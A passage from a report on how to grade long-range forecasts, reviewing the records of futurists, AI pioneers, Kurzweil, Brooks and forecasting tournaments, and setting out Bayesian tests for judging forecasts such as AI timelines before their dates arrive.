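In 1949 Heinlein wrote: "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay disputed the grade. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, 12 years after the forecast. The grade makes sense only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, which had still not arrived in 1999. The various rules would treat the sentence like this:

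| Rule | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arb | Wrong | The grader presumably had mass travel in mind |
| Luu | Right | People had travelled in space well within 50 years, and the sentence asks for no more |
| Kott and Perconti | Right | Experimental use before the deadline is enough |
| Fye and colleagues | No grade | Heinlein named no year |
| Muehlhauser | No grade | Reasonable readings give different answers, and there is no probability to score |

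Heinlein does better here under Luu's rule than under Arb's, although Luu's is the harshest on most futurists. Luu's rule grades the words as written, so a forecaster can't be marked down because of a grader's guess about what they meant. If 1999 were treated as the stated year under the rule used by Fye and colleagues, Heinlein would be wrong, because the event would have had to happen between 1984 and 2014 and Gagarin flew in 1961.

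Arb offered critics $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet they persuaded it to correct. Correcting this one would raise Heinlein's share only from 32% to 33%, but a few dozen similar corrections could change the ranking of the three writers.

### The longest horizon on record

The longest horizon with systematic accuracy data is about 50 years, a third of the 150 considered here. The data come from Arb's grading of forecasts such as Asimov's for 2014. The 50-year figure is itself uncertain because most of the forecasts had no clear date, and Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts. Only 25 forecasts by the three writers were dated, difficult and purely about technology, and 11 of those were right.

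Tetlock's study is the only one here that scores probabilities against a baseline, and its longest forecasts cover 25 years, a sixth of the 150 years considered in this report. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated further by fitting a curve to the decline in accuracy between 5 and 25 years. On this curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50% soon after the 50-year mark, while the experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons are still better than that after a century. But the curve is fitted to only three horizons, and 50% is a weak baseline for rare events. To test 150-year forecasts directly today, a researcher would need a collection of forecasts from 1876.

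A small 100-year test has been running since 1997, when Tetlock also asked his forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, experts on nuclear proliferation gave 5% and non-experts gave 13%. No one used one in that time, so the experts have the better score so far, though a single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed that. For the full century, ending in 2097, the experts gave 40% and the non-experts 42%, so knowing which group has done better hardly changes the forecast.

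## How forecasts about AI and robots have turned out

A few forecasts about intelligent machines are old enough to test a horizon of 150 years. The best known come from Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand. On June 13, 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler traced machines back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley, much as Darwin had traced animals back to simpler ancestors, and argued that machines were still evolving. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before they ruled over people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines for fear that they would take over.

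The letter is now 163 years old and the novel 154, but nobody can grade either, because Butler gave no date or probability. "A question of time" can turn out right but never wrong, because a supporter can always answer that the time hasn't come yet. Butler also didn't say what would count as machines ruling people. He could have claimed success within his own lifetime if it's enough that people can't live without machines, but he couldn't claim it even today if machines have to give the orders.

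It isn't clear how seriously Butler meant his forecast. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of 19th-century ideas about machines and evolution, mentions that he had recently published a dialogue in the same newspaper in which one character defended Darwin's theory and another attacked it. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the chapters on machines were making fun of Darwin, which Butler denied. The blog Rough Type reposted the whole letter because of newer warnings about AI and suggested that its resonance "may be greater than ever", but a forecast this vague can sound timely in any decade when machines are improving.

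### The first decades of AI

Alan Turing's forecast from 1950 is much easier to check. He wrote that in about 50 years, computers with storage for about a billion binary digits would play his imitation game well enough to fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Home computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program had convincingly fooled 30% of judges in open conversation. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, according to the competition's organisers, and GPT-4 fooled 54% in 2024. Turing's date was therefore about 14 years too early if Goostman counts and about 24 if it doesn't. Fye and colleagues' rule for technology forecasts allows an error of 30% of the horizon, or 15 years here, so Turing's forecast passes only if Goostman counts. But Turing's 30% threshold was low, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled 23% of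 judges in five-minute tests in 2025.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected much faster progress. In a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few people outside the field have heard of it. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly important, but its proof came 59 years after Simon's deadline, and Alpöge guided the approach.

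Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources and puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted date had slipped by 16 years in eight years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

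Some of the famous forecasts are less extreme than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he described the jobs in which people would keep an advantage, so he may not have meant machines that match people at everything. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly gave Turing's first name as "Ronald". In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave a range of five to 500 years.

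The optimists were also more vocal than their colleagues. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. More than half therefore chose a period that ended without human-level AI. Few of these scientists published a date, so judging the field by Simon and Good leaves them out.

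### Always 20 years away

The best-known study of past AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Experts often differed from one another by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

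The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date came before then, so the failed group could include almost no long-range predictions. Armstrong and Sotala also compared the dates that experts and non-experts gave, not their accuracy, which nobody could measure while most of the dates were still in the future.

They found evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

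The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. In that column, the label "expert authority" covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Brooks, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

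Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts (2015), using a cleaned version of the data, found that in predictions made since 2000, the median date from other AI researchers was 18 years later than the median from those working on human-level AI. This could mean that people who know the problem best see it as easier, or that people who think it's easy choose to work on it. The groups are small, with 16 and 13 people.

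In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that experts are still poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They disagree widely, many of their past predictions failed, and psychologists find that people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this. Forecasters get almost no feedback because human-level AI has never been built.

The data have other problems. AI Impacts noticed that under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" produce dates 50 years apart, though most people probably mean much the same by both. Public statements also come from people with something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar groups, the survey dates were about a decade later. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, one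 close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. People who volunteer a date do seem to tend to say "in about 20 years", but it's hard to tell how common this is among everyone else. The most recent of these predictions also haven't come due, since someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was forecasting 2030.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

A person who makes many dated predictions gives graders more to check. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers from the website Youtopia marked them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

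| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil had graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct, or 127 of 147 (86%) in another version. Both rates are at least twice what either group of volunteers gave him. Some of the gap comes from definitions. For example, one reader noticed that Kurzweil seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

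Kurzweil's score also depended on how Armstrong divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half the credit for saying that most roads wouldn't change. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success.

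Kurzweil's hit rate fell by almost half when the horizon doubled from 10 to 20 years. The predictions and graders also differed, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole drop. Most of his errors came from expecting inventions such as virtual reality and nanotube circuits long before they were common, if they arrived at all. Some readers suspected that he was right about the technology and wrong only about the date, which graders could test by marking the same list again in 2029. The volunteer graders also had to ignore Covid, which made two of his 2019 predictions come true a year late by moving most teaching and meetings online. The technology for both had existed for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it.

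### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks had complained that nobody holds pundits accountable for being wrong, so on January 1, 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving and electric cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three labels: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2050.

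He first asked how far each technology had got. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he thought it was a very long way off, and even a working prototype had years to go. He then added time for people to adopt it. His example of slow adoption was IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. By his rules, he would have expected universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried only 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the kind.

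In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth annual review of his predictions, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic", although many people had thought him a pessimist in 2018. He compared his record with 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he had collected from executives and others in 2017. Eighteen of those were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

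Brooks's latest grades appeared in the middle of 2026. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven predictions early because he thought their outcomes were already certain. In six of them he had said that something wouldn't happen yet. The seventh, that private companies would be taking tourists on short spaceflights more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Nineteen predictions are still open, five of them in the "not in my lifetime" group. The table shows a selection from both posts:

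| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What Brooks reported |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In use in 2025 | Not yet, so he was too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
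| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| A robot that carries parcels from the van into the house | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people assist the cars remotely |

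A "no earlier than" forecast leaves a lot of room for error. If robots never carry parcels into houses, Brooks will have been right that they wouldn't do it before 2028, even though he now thinks he was far too hopeful. His high hit rate shows that he was good at spotting hype, but it is much weaker evidence that he can name the right year. Like Kurzweil, he grades his own forecasts.

His most doubtful grade concerns Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. Brooks admits that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived eight years sooner. He doesn't count it, because the cars rely on remote human help when they get stuck. The evidence for this is good. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos blocked junctions all over San Francisco, and the company explained that its cars had sent too many requests for confirmation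 at dark traffic lights. Brooks also finds that the cars rarely drop him right at his house. But he accepted remote help when he graded the prediction about 50 cities, where it made no difference to the result, and by that standard the 2032 prediction has already failed.

He also graded himself generously on language models, which are a form of deep learning and so can hardly be the next big thing "beyond" it. But he may have been too strict in not giving himself the point for the conversational agent, since by 2025 some chatbots could keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next.

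Brooks's predictions about robots have needed no such adjustments. Since 2018 he has become more pessimistic about robots in homes. He has seen no demonstration of one that can cope with steps, clutter and people, and he dismisses videos of dancing humanoids as theatre. Brooks runs a company that makes warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in this opinion, but he also has a lot of experience. Another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. One of his five new predictions for the decade to 2036 is that robot hands in everyday use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones.

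### Groups of forecasters since 2021

Contests in which many people gave probabilities for the same questions are the best evidence of what well-informed people in general expected, which volunteers' grades for one man's predictions can't show.

From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasts of how well AI would do on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI's scores were at the far optimistic end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers forecast more accurately in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

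The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for what AI actually achieved:

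| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes of all four questions surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' forecast of 8.6% is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his comparison with Yudkowsky.

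Forecasts about climate technology erred in the other direction, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

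In both fields, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore just mean that they are more hopeful about their own subjects, rather than better at forecasting.

Neither group did much better than simple rules. Individual forecasters failed to beat a program that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate and probably beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. Members of the public did far worse than either group. Their typical score would have ranked at about the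 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whom to trust on the long-range ones, but it didn't. People who had been accurate by 2025 held much the same range of views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 as people who had been inaccurate, and the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 results, though, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

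#### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of surprises and could adjust. A survey then asked 421 people, most of whom had found it through X or an AI newsletter, what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this was an unusually optimistic group. Epoch AI analysed the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
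|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
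| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated progress in software and underestimated it in hacking and computer use. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, since OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24% by the time many people answered. The median forecast was furthest off in hacking, where several people had argued that the test was hard but had not looked at the trend in its scores.

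The largest error was in revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast, even though the forecast looked only a year ahead and most of those surveyed were enthusiasts. The starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four dangers from its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasters' Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended, so nobody could settle that question.

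#### A Millennium Prize Problem in 14 months

A more recent surprise came in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which a foundation offered $1 million each. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months after the survey.

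As a yes/no forecast, 60% was reasonable and scores 0.16. The timing was surprising, though not astonishing. If the experts had spread their 60% with the same hazard rate every year until the end of 2040, they would have given the first 14 months about a 7% chance. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem as their example of something nobody could date. They thought its age hinted that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved", and it was solved 14 years later.

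### From too early to too late

For software, the direction of error seems to have changed. Turing, Simon and Good gave dates that were too early. In the contests since 2021, most of the large errors about what AI can do have been too late, and the latest of these errors is only weeks old.

However, the two sets of forecasters answered different questions. The founders mostly predicted machines with broadly human abilities, decades ahead. Forecasters in the recent contests predicted scores on particular tests, usually within three years. Researchers tend to design tests that current models fail but future ones might pass, so the questions come from areas where progress is likely. Forecasters could be too cautious about tests and still too optimistic about human-level AI. Nobody will know whether they are until more of the dates predicted for human-level AI have passed, and the latest of those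 are more than a century away.

Forecasters also seem to have learned. Steinhardt's researchers improved after one year, and the median forecasts for 2025 were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and nearly right on two. If the correction continues, there will be no need to add several years to every forecast because AI "always takes longer", or to subtract several because it has recently been quicker, since forecasters will already have adjusted for those mistakes.

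Progress in robots has been slower. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates for robots in the home have held, while executives' dates for driverless cars were too early, as forecasts were in the 1960s. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines have also arrived later than forecast. A robot has to work safely in each kitchen, and someone has to build and pay for every copy. A company can offer a better language model to millions of people on the day it is finished, through computers and phones they already own. That easier distribution would explain why forecasters underestimated AI revenue, although revenue measures adoption, which Brooks expects to be slow.

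The division between software and hardware isn't perfect. Brooks had made no forecast for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and its success surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Engineers already had a working rocket in 2018 and only had to launch it more often, whereas Brooks has yet to see a robot that can look after an old person. We can also learn little from his grades about robots in factories, which are tidier than homes.

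Simon made a similar distinction in 1960, in the passage that people quote as hype. He expected people to keep their advantage longest in jobs that need "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough", and in some face-to-face services. His 20-year timeline was wrong, but 66 years later his description of those jobs is still a fair description of the work Brooks thinks robots can't do.

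## How to judge a forecast before its date arrives

Simon lived to see his 20-year forecast fail, but nobody alive today will see how a forecast for 2176 turns out. Some evidence about its accuracy will arrive much sooner.

### What the early years can show

Suppose Bob's median date for an event is 150 years away, Ann's is 20, and both assume a constant hazard rate. For Bob, the chance that the event has not happened yet halves every 150 years, so he gives it a 1 − 0.5^(10/150) = 4.5% chance of happening in the first ten years. For Ann, it halves every 20 years, so she gives it a 1 − 0.5^(10/20) = 29% chance.

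Bob gave a 95.5% chance that ten years would pass without the event, and Ann gave a 71% chance. If that happens, the evidence favours Bob by the ratio of the two, which is only 1.35 to 1, and someone who had trusted them equally should be 57% confident in Bob's view. If the event does happen within the ten years, the evidence favours Ann by 6.5 to 1, and the same person should be 87% confident in her view.

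| Years from now | Bob's chance by then | Ann's chance by then | If it hasn't happened, favours Bob by | If it has, favours Ann by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 29% | 1.35 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 9% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 30 | 13% | 65% | 2.5 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 50 | 21% | 82% | 4.5 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

It would take 62 years without machine intelligence to favour Bob as strongly as its arrival in the first ten would favour Ann. Even then, those years would mostly be evidence against Ann rather than for Bob's particular date. A third person with a median 500 years away would do slightly better than Bob in every decade without an arrival, and after 150 such years would be ahead of him by only 1.6 to 1. An early arrival could therefore nearly refute a very long forecast within a decade, but nothing that happens in a lifetime can do much to confirm it.

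The question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is just as lopsided. If he does, the evidence favours the AI experts (9%) over the superforecasters (1%) by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 and 75% for 2100, while the AI experts gave 46% and 87%, though only five experts answered. The superforecasters' numbers imply a hazard rate that rises from about 0.1% a year before 2030 to more than 2% after 2050. People who expect a rising hazard rate give AGI a low probability in the early years, so a decade without it is even weaker evidence about their forecasts than about Bob's.

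### Milestones

Nearer events can provide better evidence if the two forecasters disagree about them. Suppose Bob gives a 10% chance, and Ann a 60% chance, that a robot will be able to clean an unfamiliar house by 2036. If the robot appears by then, the evidence favours Ann by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Bob by 2.25 to 1 (90/40), as much as he would gain from 27 years of waiting.

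In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini poses about 30 questions on what AI will be able to do in the next few years. Forecasters answer half with a probability and half with a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Each January from 2026 to 2030, he emails people who signed up to remind them what they said. He chose questions whose answers events can refute. For example, a single game would refute the claim that AI will never beat a human at Go, unlike the claim that "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute.

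A good score on such questions doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast. In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 had almost no relation to their views about 2100. Forecasters can also claim, after a milestone is reached, that it never mattered.

A 2019 survey suggests that AI researchers didn't connect milestones very closely with human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares its answers with those from 2016 and finds that the 2019 respondents expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved about 25 years closer, and the date for doing well in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, moved 29 years closer. But the date for human-level AI hardly changed, and the survey found no significant correlation between people's milestone dates and their dates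 for human-level AI.

Soon afterwards, in March 2020, DeepMind reached one of those milestones by publishing a system that beat the human benchmark on Atari video games. The 2016 group had not expected this until 2033. But across all the milestones, the group's forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. Judging the forecasts by Atari alone would give the wrong impression, which is a good reason to score the whole list.

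Denying that a milestone matters can also be honest. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 didn't mean that human-level AI was close. To tell an honest denial from a convenient one, somebody has to ask the forecaster beforehand how each result would change the long-range forecast. Bob gives the distant event a 50% chance by 2176, and the house-cleaning robot a 10% chance by 2036. If he says that the robot's arrival would raise his long-range forecast to 80%, then he must lower it to 46.7% if the robot hasn't appeared by 2036, because the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to his current 50% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 46.7% = 50%).

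Bob may instead reply that the robot would leave his forecast at 50%. Then the robot isn't a milestone for his forecast, and the questioner should suggest something else. If nothing that could happen in the next 30 years would change his mind, nobody can test his forecast in that time, and people should know this before they rely on it. Brooks's prediction that robot hands will still be "pathetic" in 2036 would make a useful milestone if he added how a dexterous hand by then would change his date of 2200.

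### Changes of mind

How a forecaster revises a probability is also evidence about its quality. If they already expect to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. More exactly, their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. Their reaction makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but if they had expected AI to improve that much, they should have been worried already.

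A sound forecast can drift steadily in one direction, especially when the question is whether something will happen by a given date, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. If Bob's event hasn't happened by 2036, his 50% chance for 2176 should have fallen to 47.6%. He can expect this fall and still be right to say 50% today, because it is balanced by the 4.5% chance that the event happens by 2036 and his forecast rises to 100%.

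Median dates drift even more visibly. With a constant hazard rate, Bob's median is always 150 years ahead, so after ten years without human-level AI it should move from 2176 to 2186. Under the base-rate rule with a start in 1956, the median should move twice as fast, from 2096 to 2116. Someone who keeps saying that human-level AI is 150 years away may therefore be consistent. Drift is suspicious only when it differs from what the original forecast implied.

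#### The same 49 researchers

The 2019 survey offers a rare chance to try this on AI forecasts, because its organisers resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016. They could match the answers of 49 people. In a little over three years, this group's 50% date had moved 14 years later, to 2076.

If all 49 people had assumed a constant hazard rate, their dates should have moved by about three years, or about seven if they had used the base-rate rule. The fourteen-year shift is larger than either, which might mean that AI had progressed less than they expected. But with so few people, it could also be noise.

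The survey also asked 289 researchers who had not taken part before. Their 50% date was 2060, against 2058 for everyone who answered in 2016. (The usual figure for 2016 is 2061, but the 2019 team combined the answers differently.) The new group was asked about an easier standard, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, whereas the 2016 group dated machines that could do *every* task. Forecasts may therefore have moved later here too, even though the two dates are nearly the same.

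Since then the dates have moved the other way. On Metaculus, the median for the first general AI system came 22 years closer between January 2022 and June 2025. As long as human-level AI hasn't arrived, the forecasts described above should drift later, so a median that keeps getting earlier means forecasters keep being surprised. One surprise isn't a sign of bad forecasting, but several in the same direction suggest that people are adjusting too little each time. Such a run is much easier to spot afterwards than while it is happening.

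#### Too much movement

Forecasters can also react too strongly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, total movement should on average equal the reduction in uncertainty.

Bob starts at 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.25, which will fall to zero once the question is settled. His squared changes over the 150 years should therefore add up to about 0.25. If his forecast jumps up or down by 20 percentage points every year, each jump adds 0.04, and the total reaches 0.25 in just over six years. If he is still near 50% then, he has probably been overreacting to the news. One person can exceed 0.25 by chance, so the test works better on many forecasts together.

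A grader can sometimes find an inconsistency years before a forecast's date arrives. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, superforecasters from the same tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differed, and more people answered the second question, but it is odd that the later date got the lower probability. The tournament's experts showed the same pattern, giving 46% for 2050 and 25% for 2070.

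None of these tests can show that a forecast is right. If someone picks an arbitrary number and never updates it, the forecast will show no suspicious drift or excess movement.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts without any outcome at all. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose these rules:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
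2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
3. Pay more to people whose answers are closer to that median.

Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on a careless answer. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if one of the three always does the work and the other two know it. But their result also assumes that everyone who does the work will reach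 the same answer, which is hard to believe about human-level AI because well-informed people differ by decades.

#### Two experiments

The first experiment used questions whose answers would soon be known, so the researchers could check whether the method works. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third could win the same prizes, but only by lottery.

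The group that tried to match the superforecasters was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the experiment didn't test the method as proposed. The method has two teams predict each other's answers. In the experiment, ordinary participants predicted the answers of a panel of experts whom the researchers rewarded for being right, so they could reasonably treat the panel as a stand-in for the truth. No panel can be used this way for forecasts about 2176, because nobody can reward its members for being right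 either.

The second experiment did use two teams, each with about a dozen skilled forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast if policy didn't change was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

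Forecasters paid for accuracy might have made the same mistake, since other projections at the time were similar. But the result shows that two independent teams can agree on a ranking while both badly underestimate the total. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

### Markets that settle themselves

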